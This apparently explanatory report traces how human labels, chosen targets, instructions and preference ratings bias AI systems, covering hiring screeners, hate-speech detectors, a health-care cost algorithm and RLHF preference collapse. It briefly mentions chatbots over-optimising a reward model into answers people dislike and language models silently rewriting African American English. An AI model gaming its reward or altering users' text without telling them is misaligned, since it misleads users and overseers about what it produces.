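# How human biases enter AI systems with a human in the loop, and how they spread to millions of people

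## What bias means here and where people enter an AI system

Employers, banks, hospitals and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to interview, who gets a loan, which patients need extra care and which benefit claims to investigate. People also ask chatbots for advice and use them to draft text. People help build and run all of these systems. They may label the examples a system learns from, choose what it should predict, rate its answers, write its instructions or check its decisions. Engineers say a system has a *human in the loop* when a person helps train it or must review its outputs before they take effect.

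Bias, in the broadest sense, is a systematic lean in judgments. People can pass their biases on at any point where they enter an AI system, though someone who doesn't share a bias can sometimes catch it there. A hiring manager's bias affects that manager's applicants, but a single screening system may score applicants for many employers, so its bias can affect more people.

### One application and the people behind its score

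In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which a human resources professional sees a screening model's ratings of two applicants and then has to hire one of them. A sample screen shows applicant 269, an Italian woman between 35 and 54, next to applicant 115, a German man between 18 and 34. Both have a middling education, a high income and a low interview score, but the model gives him a plus overall and her a minus.

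Several people contributed to that minus. The researchers first chose the model's *target*, which is what it would predict. They used the number of sums a person could do correctly in five minutes. This was a perfect target for the experiment, because the researchers paid the professionals according to how many sums their chosen applicant had done. A real employer who wants a good colleague has to use a stand-in, such as a manager's appraisal or whether the last recruit stayed a year.

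The researchers then created the *labels*, the answers attached to the training examples. They had 528 people in Italy and Germany do the sums, then labelled the top 30 percent "yes" and everyone else "no". Someone had to choose that cut-off, and a person who narrowly missed it got the same label as the lowest scorer.

The researchers also chose what information the model received. One version used age, education, income and interview score. Another, which they called "generic", also used gender and nationality. Applicants 269 and 115 differ only in age, gender and nationality, so, going by what the screen shows, those characteristics account for the whole difference between her minus and his plus.

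Some systems learn from *ratings*. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a model recommends candidates to recruiters from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Jobindex trained the model on candidates' positive or negative reactions to jobs that recruiters had proposed to them. These reactions depend on recruiters' earlier judgments, since a candidate whom no recruiter contacted had nothing to react to.

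An employer that uses a chatbot to read CVs adds *instructions*. An instruction such as "Prefer candidates without career gaps" does not mention sex, but it would count against many mothers who took leave. In the *final review*, the professional looks at the plus and the minus and decides. That person may correct the model, add their own preference, or go along with the advice. The tendency to follow the advice despite contrary evidence is known as automation bias.

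### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Kaya and Bogers use a common scheme to describe how closely a person is involved. With a human in the loop, a person influences every decision. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and steps in when something looks wrong, as with industrial robots. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts alone, usually because people would be too slow or lack the knowledge. The standard example is collision detection. In hiring, a recruiter who must approve each shortlist is in the loop. A manager who watches a dashboard while the software sends out rejections is on the loop. If nobody looks at the rejections, the human is out of the loop.

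Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that "on the loop" usually means only that a person could intervene, and that "in the loop" doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can act or whether their action changes anything. They suggest asking first whether the person acts during training or during the decision. The distinction matters a great deal for applicant 269, because a rater who helped train the model last year may have made it better or worse but will never see her application.

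European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues worry that companies can avoid such rules by pointing to a human who does very little.

### How a model learns from people

The model that graded applicant 269 is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Its developers give it labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts it until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Gaudeul and colleagues used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of simple questions about the applicant, such as "is the interview score high?", chosen to best separate the "yes" examples from the "no" examples. The trees then vote on each new applicant.

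This procedure doesn't test whether the labels are fair or the target is sensible. If the men in the training data were labeled "yes" more often than the women, a question about gender separates the examples well, and the trees will use it. Removing gender from the inputs removes that question, but other inputs may still carry some of the same information, as income would wherever men earn more than women.

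A chatbot learns in two stages. In the first, *pre-training*, the developer has a model predict each next word fragment in a very large body of text from what came before. Each time, the procedure adjusts the model to make the real continuation more likely. The people who wrote the text unknowingly shape the model through their opinions and what they left out, as well as their grammar. The engineers also shape it by choosing which sites and languages to include. After pre-training, the model can continue a document, but it is an unreliable assistant.

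*Post-training* turns the model into a chatbot. People write examples of good answers, and raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. One widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model towards the answers raters prefer. Developers also write guidelines on what raters should value, and the company that deploys the chatbot usually adds its own standing instructions. Far more people therefore influence the chatbot than influenced the classifier, and most of them express a preference, whereas the classifier's labellers recorded a result.

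### Error, gap and slant

People use the word "bias" for several different complaints, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Bias can mean *error against a known truth*. The applicants in the experiment each completed a known number of sums. If a model consistently predicted fewer sums for women than they had completed, anyone with the score sheet could calculate the size and direction of the error.

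Bias can also mean a *gap between groups*. At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers measured what share of the women and what share of the men in the database the model placed among its top recommendations. The women's share was 0.699 times the men's. This ratio alone doesn't show whether the recommendations were mistaken.

A model with a lower error rate can have a wider gap between groups. Gaudeul and colleagues' generic hiring model, which strongly favoured men, matched its labels 91.3 percent of the time. The version without gender and nationality matched them 84.5 percent of the time, or about 36 fewer correct answers on 528 people. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not hold back a separate set of people for a final test. Still, a developer who cared only about the error rate would have kept gender in the model.

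The remaining complaint is about a *slant on a question of values*, such as whether the law should hold an employer liable for a hiring test that unintentionally screens out more of one racial group. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel says it should not, arguing that such liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), defends such liability in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as a way to make sure that a screening tool measures what the job requires. The EEOC enforces US law against job discrimination.

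A chatbot that always argued Burrows's side, or always the Justice Department's, would have a slant. Parts of the dispute can be looked up, such as what a court held in a case or how many people of each group passed a test. But people who know all the same facts still disagree about how much weight to give equal treatment against the removal of unfair barriers, and that question has no factual answer. Hiring more raters does not settle it either, because a majority vote shows only what most of those raters think. Researchers can measure a slant only by comparing it with a reference point that somebody has chosen, such as the survey answers of a country's population.

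### Measuring a gap: selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A gap is easy to calculate, unlike a slant. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable decision. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a screening system passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.

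US agencies adopted a threshold for this ratio in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, in the regulations of the EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". The ratio in the example is below 0.8, so an investigator should ask why. According to the agencies' commentary, the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, the rule supports only an initial inference and does not settle whether anyone discriminated unlawfully.

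Luck is one possible explanation. In an example from the commentary, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the Black selection rate is 0.75 times the white rate. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies would not act on numbers that small. Luck is a poor explanation in the 60-and-42 example, because if both groups had the same underlying chance, a gap at least that wide would occur in only about one in ninety rounds of hiring.

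The pool of applicants may also be unusual. A recruitment drive aimed at one group can bring in many people who lack a required licence, which lowers that group's selection rate even though the employer treated everyone alike. Or the test may screen for something the job needs. The Office of Legal Counsel sets out the stages by which US law addresses that possibility. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

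A selection-rate ratio above 0.8 does not rule out adverse impact. In a hypothetical example from the commentary, a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of white applicants. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the ratio is 0.94. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and with a large enough sample the agencies would treat that as adverse impact.

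The Jobindex figures need the same care. The ratio of women to men was 0.699 for the model's top recommendations, 0.813 for candidates whom recruiters contacted after searching on their own, and 0.854 where recruiters had looked at the model's list first. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the jobs in the last two groups may differ. The comparison also includes everyone with a CV online, whether or not they suited the vacancy. If more vacancies came from male-dominated trades, the ratio would fall even if no one acted unfairly. Kaya and Bogers looked at 87 job categories separately and found women over-represented among contacted candidates in only 13, so the mix of trades probably doesn't fully explain the imbalance. An investigator would also have to find out how well each candidate fitted each job, which Kaya and Bogers did not measure.

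The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would make a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. Liability for disparate impact would remain, according to the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The rule's arithmetic is useful regardless of its legal status. Software toolkits for checking AI systems already use the ratio, though Watkins and Chen (2024) warn that its meaning there clashes with the legal terms it came from.

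### Mistakes that vary and mistakes that repeat

Two hiring processes can have the same error rate but spread their errors differently among applicants. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same three firms, and each firm wrongly rejects one in ten. If the firms' recruiters make *random errors*, independently of one another, through tiredness or haste, each firm rejects about 100 people, but mostly different people, and only about one person is rejected by all three. If the firms instead use software that misreads the same kind of CV, they make a *systematic error* and all reject the same 100 people, who get no offer from any of them. This is the main worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers share one screening system.

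Real recruiters make some errors that vary from person to person, such as those made on a bad afternoon, and others that come from prejudices they often share. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments in which recruiters judged otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the name at the top. Human error is not purely random, and a fair comparison with a machine has to allow for that.

The same distinction applies to training. Labellers' random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, so the model loses some accuracy but doesn't become biased. When most labellers give lower ratings to text in the same dialect, the model learns that bias, and more examples from the same labellers reinforce it.

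The two are easier to tell apart over time. The EEOC's commentary treats a low selection rate as adverse impact if it continues long enough to form a pattern, even where a single round of hiring would have been too small to judge. Jobindex never retrained its model during the 27 months of the study, and women were under-represented in the model's recommendations throughout. An auditor can test for a steady skew like this by running the same applications through the software again with one detail changed, which is hard to do with a recruiter who remembers the first set. A single fix then applies to every later applicant.

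## Training labels and the choice of what to predict

Most developers have no score sheet like the one in the hiring experiment. Before a model can learn which posts are offensive or which patients are sick, someone has to decide what to record as the right answer. Raters disagree about which posts are offensive, and the developer usually keeps only one of their answers. For patients, the developer may record a precise measure of something other than sickness, such as a medical bill.

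### How a disagreement becomes a label

Suppose a company wants software that removes offensive posts. It writes instructions, hires raters through a crowdwork site, shows each post to five of them, and uses the most common answer as the label. A post that three raters call offensive gets the same label as one that all five call offensive, and the model is not trained on the two dissenting answers.

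The mix of raters decides many of these votes. Suppose three-quarters of a site's raters find an expression offensive, and the other quarter, who grew up with it, do not. With five raters per post, the minority will win the vote about one time in ten. With fifteen, they will win less than one time in fifty. Using more raters per post from the same site makes the labels more consistent but almost entirely removes the minority's view.

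Parappan and Henao (2026) argue in *Labels have Human Values* that majority voting treats disagreement as noise. That is reasonable when raters disagree because of careless mistakes, but not when they hold different values. Training on every answer instead doesn't solve the problem, because the model then averages over the raters and the most common outlook dominates. Parappan and Henao sort the answers by the values behind them, for instance by grouping raters' written reasons, and train a model to give a separate probability for each group. Their model predicted people's judgments better than the alternatives they tested. A platform that used it would still have to choose which group's probability to use when deciding what to delete.

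### African American English in hate-speech data

The best-known evidence on skewed labels concerns African American English, a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. In 2019 Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 percent. Speakers of the dialect use the first sentence to mean the second, without insult. Perspective had learned from labels from crowdworkers who had no information about who wrote each text.

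Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced the pattern to the training data. They examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to build hate-speech detectors. The first had about 25,000 tweets, which its creators gathered starting from a list of 1,000 hate-speech terms, and at least three crowdworkers labeled each tweet. The second had about 100,000 tweets, with five workers per tweet. Sap and colleagues used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

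Those correlations don't prove that the raters were biased, since the search terms might have picked up more real abuse in one dialect than in the other. So Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and looked at how it classified tweets that the raters had not labelled offensive. The first classifier flagged 46.3 percent of these as offensive if they were in African American English, and 9.0 percent if they were in the English more typical of white users. The second flagged 26.0 and 4.5 percent as "abusive". Judged by the raters' own labels, harmless tweets in African American English were about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

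The first classifier's accuracy would have hidden this bias. It agreed with the labels on 94.3 percent of the tweets in African American English and 87.5 percent of the others. Raters had labeled the great majority of the dialect tweets in that collection offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them usually matched the labels.

When Sap and colleagues ran the first classifier on a separate collection of ordinary tweets, it gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7 percent probability of being "offensive", compared with 18.5 percent for tweets in white-aligned English. On tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0 percent for African American authors and 13.5 percent for white authors. The survey comparison is probably safer, because it doesn't infer dialect from some of the same words that raters found offensive. Both comparisons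 assume that tweets from the two groups are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues say they did not test. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same tendency in classifiers trained on each of the five collections they tried, so it is unlikely to come from one team's choice of tweets or raters.

### What the raters were told, and what they believed

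Sap and colleagues also tested whether different instructions changed the labels. They hired new raters to judge 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions, with five ratings per tweet for each set. One group got ordinary instructions, another saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third had to think about the author's likely race.

Under ordinary instructions, raters said the African American English tweets could offend someone in 42.5 percent of ratings. The share fell to 33.1 percent when raters knew the dialect and to 30.1 percent when they considered race. The wording of the question mattered even more, since raters given the ordinary instructions said the tweet offended them personally in only 26.9 percent of ratings. A company that asks "Could this offend anyone?" will therefore collect many more "offensive" labels than one that asks "Does this offend you?", even with the same raters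 and tweets.

We can't tell from the experiment which set of labels is correct. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues warn that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Some biased labels are mistakes, as when a rater misreads a friendly greeting that people who use it could have explained. The others reflect raters' values, such as their views on whether a platform should remove a vulgar joke.

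In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues studied how raters' beliefs relate to the labels they give. In two online studies, politically and demographically varied participants answered questions about their beliefs and rated posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English or vulgarity. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Telling all raters to be stricter or more lenient would not correct both tendencies, because either change would make one of them worse. These are associations, and something else about the raters may explain part of them, but a company's labels will still vary with its raters' beliefs even if it never asks about them.

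### Dialect in newer systems

Newer tests still show a dialect gap. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, on text in African American English and in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English, and the average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. A ratio like 8.8 can occur even when both scores are close to zero, so it is a poor measure of how many posts a platform would delete.

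That number depends on a threshold that a person sets. Suppose a harmless post scores 0.40 in standard English and 0.72 in dialect. If a platform deletes everything that scores above 0.50, it removes only the dialect version. A threshold of 0.80 would keep both versions, and 0.30 would remove both. Ghimire argues that the threshold, which seems neutral, is the more worrying part because it turns a difference in scores into a difference in treatment.

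Ghimire measured only the model's outputs, so the cause could be the labels, the selection of texts or something the model learned in pre-training. The selection of texts can bias a model even when every label is correct. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes how a model wrongly learns to treat a word that names a group as a sign of abuse if the word appears mostly in abusive training examples. The filter may then flag an ordinary sentence in which a member of that group uses the word.

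Researchers have since looked for dialect bias outside content moderation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that language models, which power chatbots, change the dialect into standard English without notifying the user. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examines software that detects emotions in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares a model's bias when a user's profile states who they are with its bias when only their dialect suggests it. If dialect alone produces bias, deleting race from the profile would not eliminate it.

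### When the label is accurate but the target is wrong

In a major study of bias in health care software, the labels were sums of money from insurance records. These labels were accurate, so better raters and clearer instructions would not have helped.

Many American health systems run "care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, inputs and outcomes of one such product at a large academic hospital. Journalists soon identified it as Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group (for example, in PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*).

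The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients with scores above the 55th percentile.

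At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients with the same score had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. To measure the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A better product would not necessarily reach 46.5 percent, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no software would have in advance.

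Yet the software predicted its target, spending, well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In a reply quoted in NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum said the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The large error appeared when the scores were compared with patients' illness instead.

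### Two patients with the same need

This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally sick. Suppose two patients have identical illnesses, and each would use $10,000 of care next year if nothing stood in the way. The first patient gets all of it. The second can't easily leave work for appointments and lives far from a specialist, so gets only $7,000 of care. Software that predicts spending perfectly will forecast $10,000 and $7,000. If the program's cut-off is $8,000, only the first patient gets a nurse.

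To reach $8,000 in spending, the second patient would have to need about $11,430 of care, since 70 percent of that is $8,000. Someone with the first patient's access qualifies with a need of $8,000, so the second patient has to need 43 percent more care to qualify. More data or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the forecast of $7,000 in spending is already correct.

In the hospital's records, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was $1,144 when comparing patients with the same specific illnesses. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and child care kept some of them from getting care, and that discrimination by doctors and distrust probably contributed too. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more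 preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. The spending data therefore reflected the effects of many earlier encounters between patients and staff.

Comparing averages would not have revealed the bias. Black patients had higher average costs than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. They made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the cut-off, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. A check under the four-fifths rule would therefore have found no disadvantage to them. An auditor can detect the bias only by comparing equally sick patients, which requires health records as well as scores.

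Gaps in health spending also exist along lines other than race. In testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that less is spent on poorer, rural and less-educated patients than on others with the same conditions.

### How much the doctors corrected

The hospital kept doctors in the loop. They received information from the records of patients above the 55th percentile and could weigh it against what they knew. If they had noticed that some of these patients were sicker than their scores suggested, they could have undone part of the bias.

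The doctors undid very little of the bias in the scores. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2 percent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with a simulated lottery that enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score level, without regard to race or health. The lottery group was 18.3 percent Black, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced a group that was 26.9 percent Black. By this measure, the doctors closed about a tenth of the gap between the lottery and selection by predicted health.

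The doctors' choices were also no better than the lottery at finding people with many illnesses. The enrolled patients had 3.3 percent of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent for patients picked by the lottery and 6.4 percent for those with the worst predicted health at each score level. The doctors may have had good reasons that the data didn't capture. Enrolment also depended on which clinic a patient used, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance was continuous. So the comparison tests one hospital's whole review process, of which doctors' judgment is only a part. Still, a hospital could not have relied on this process to catch the software's mistakes.

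### Seventy million people or two hundred million

Reports of the study give different figures for the number of people affected. The figure for the single product is 70 million. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), says that one algorithm drives this decision for "over 70 million people in the US", and Obermeyer repeated the number in a later talk, covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. The figure of 200 million is an industry estimate of about how many Americans health systems and insurers assess each year with this whole class of risk-prediction tools. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) gave a third figure, 100 million, for Optum's product.

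All of these figures are for people who receive a score. Far fewer were close enough to a cut-off for the bias to change what happened to them. At the hospital in the study, only 1.3 percent of the yearly patient records showed enrolment in the program. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias in about 50,000 people, and Optum then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million, but no one had measured it in 200 million.

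There is decent evidence that other products had the same fault, because they predicted the same thing. In 2020, Ross reported for the health news site STAT that at least half a dozen other common products predicted costs in a similar way. In one case, an algorithm scored a white patient four times as high as a Black patient with very similar health problems.

### What happened when the target changed

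Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. All three left out race. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
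|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The health model was worse at finding expensive patients, as expected, but that loss matters little for a program that aims to keep sick people out of hospital. The patients it flagged accounted for almost as much avoidable spending as those flagged by the cost model, and about 40 percent more chronic illness.

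The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data. Among 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to include an improved version in a later release.

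### Whether anyone fixed the products

The 84 percent figure comes from a test on existing data, though it is often presented as the final outcome. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that in October 2019, New York officials told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies, according to Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

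Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that the senators' letters had had a great impact, but that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today." He added that many developers still sold cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". It is therefore very unlikely that the whole industry had repaired its algorithms by then. He named no products, so it is unclear from his testimony whether Optum ever sold the repaired version.

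Some organisations have chosen targets other than total cost. The Hilltop Institute, a research centre in Maryland, runs a model that predicts avoidable hospital events and scores Medicare patients every month. *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (Goetschius, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the model for bias by race and sex. Hilltop built the model and employed the main researchers on the test, so this was not an outside audit, but it does show that such a target can work in routine use.

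### Why developers keep choosing convenient targets

Cost is easy to use because every insurance claim already contains it, in dollars and in a standard form. But as Obermeyer told the senators, "there is no variable available called 'future health needs.'" Someone who wants to predict health has to decide which illnesses count and how to weigh them, and then find them in records made for other purposes. Industry comparisons also encourage companies to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them on how accurately they predicted cost, so a company that had switched to predicting illness would probably have looked worse.

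Hospitals and insurers also have a commercial reason to choose this target. They often bear some of the financial risk when patients need expensive care, so they want to know who will need it. According to the 2019 conference abstract, the software was optimising the right thing from the private perspective, and the trouble was that society also cares about health. A defender of the product could reasonably add that a care program has to pay for itself.

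That defence only partly justifies the choice. Obermeyer and colleagues report that these programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A buyer who cared only about savings should therefore have asked for predictions of *avoidable* costs. In the hospital's data, that change would have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 percent. This is more than half of the improvement from switching to a health target, and it keeps the financial aim, so habit and convenience must explain a good deal of the choice.

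Like cost, hospital readmission is a convenient stand-in for need. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) reviewed four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Readmission measures use of care, so a patient who needs to come back but can't get there counts as a success. None of the validation studies they found for these models had compared performance for Black and white patients. Wang and colleagues looked for ways that bias could arise but did not measure how much there was. Obermeyer and colleagues see similar problems outside medicine. Police software predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers look, and hiring software may predict managers' ratings or resemblance to employees the firm already values.

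A poor target also changes which inputs are useful. Wang and colleagues describe a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither has much to do with strokes, but both are signs that a person sees doctors often. Developers normally welcome any input that improves a prediction, and inputs like these improve it by making it follow access to care more closely. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the care-management case and examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model with a biased target selects.

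Even the health target in Obermeyer's study, a count of diagnosed chronic conditions, is a proxy for health. Doctors can only diagnose people who come to see them, so the count will miss some illness among people with the worst access to care, and the true gap may be wider than the one the researchers found. The researchers partly guarded against this by checking blood tests and blood pressure, though those also require a visit.

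Finding a bad target doesn't always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the care-management problem and reports that 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets. But the method can only compare recorded targets, so a company that has only billing data can't use it to discover that bills are a bad target.

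## Preference ratings and the cultural values of chatbots

A developer can't look up which answers are good, just as a hospital can't look up patients' future health needs. Most chatbot developers use the answers that raters prefer as a stand-in. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply draws on the user's faith, and another gives secular advice about how healing takes time. Neither reply is wrong, and which one the chatbot learns to give depends partly on who rates the replies and how training combines their choices, and partly on what the model tended to write before anyone rated it.

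### From paired answers to a trained chatbot

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already learned from example answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the best one.

The developer then trains a *reward model* on the raters' choices. This is usually a copy of a language model, altered so that it gives each answer a number, the reward, instead of writing text. The Bradley–Terry formula links rewards to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

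probability that a rater chooses A over B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50 percent. If A's reward is about 0.41 higher, the probability is 60 percent, because exp(0.41) is about 1.5, the odds in a 60/40 split. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

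In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is an imperfect guide, so a chatbot trained only to maximise its score can drift into answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The procedure maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

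where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the divergence, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its starting probability, and average this over the answers the new model gives.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that reward − β × log(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

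new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) × a constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum.

### What a 60/40 split becomes

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the religious reply to the grieving user and 40 percent prefer the secular one, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. The reward model learns a difference in reward that corresponds to odds of 1.5 in favor of the religious reply. The last step divides that difference by β, which raises the odds to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the odds stay at 1.5, and the chatbot gives the religious reply 60 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the chatbot gives the religious reply about 98 percent of the time.

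The last column of the table shows what happens if the starting model wrote the religious reply only 1 percent of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Religious reply, from a 50% start | Religious reply, from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | about 58 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell write in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that when raters split 80/20 and β is 0.1, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without any penalty, the answer with the highest reward gets all the probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls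 this "preference collapse".

These figures rest on several assumptions. The reward model has to reproduce the raters' split exactly, and training has to reach the optimum, though developers often stop earlier. The rewards also have to keep their original scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Finally, the example allows only two replies, whereas a real chatbot could ask whether the user is religious, which most raters in both camps might prefer. The 98 percent figure shows that a modest majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the chatbot, but it is not a forecast for any product.

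Developers sometimes want to favour the majority's choices because this filters out random errors, as majority voting on labels does. In an open collection of ratings from the AI company Anthropic, raters disagreed with one another 37 percent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Favouring the majority becomes a problem when the minority's choices reflect real preferences.

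### One reward for people who want different things

A reward model receives the prompt and the answers but usually no information about the rater who chose between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Students from these families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some low-income students may never find out how they could afford college.

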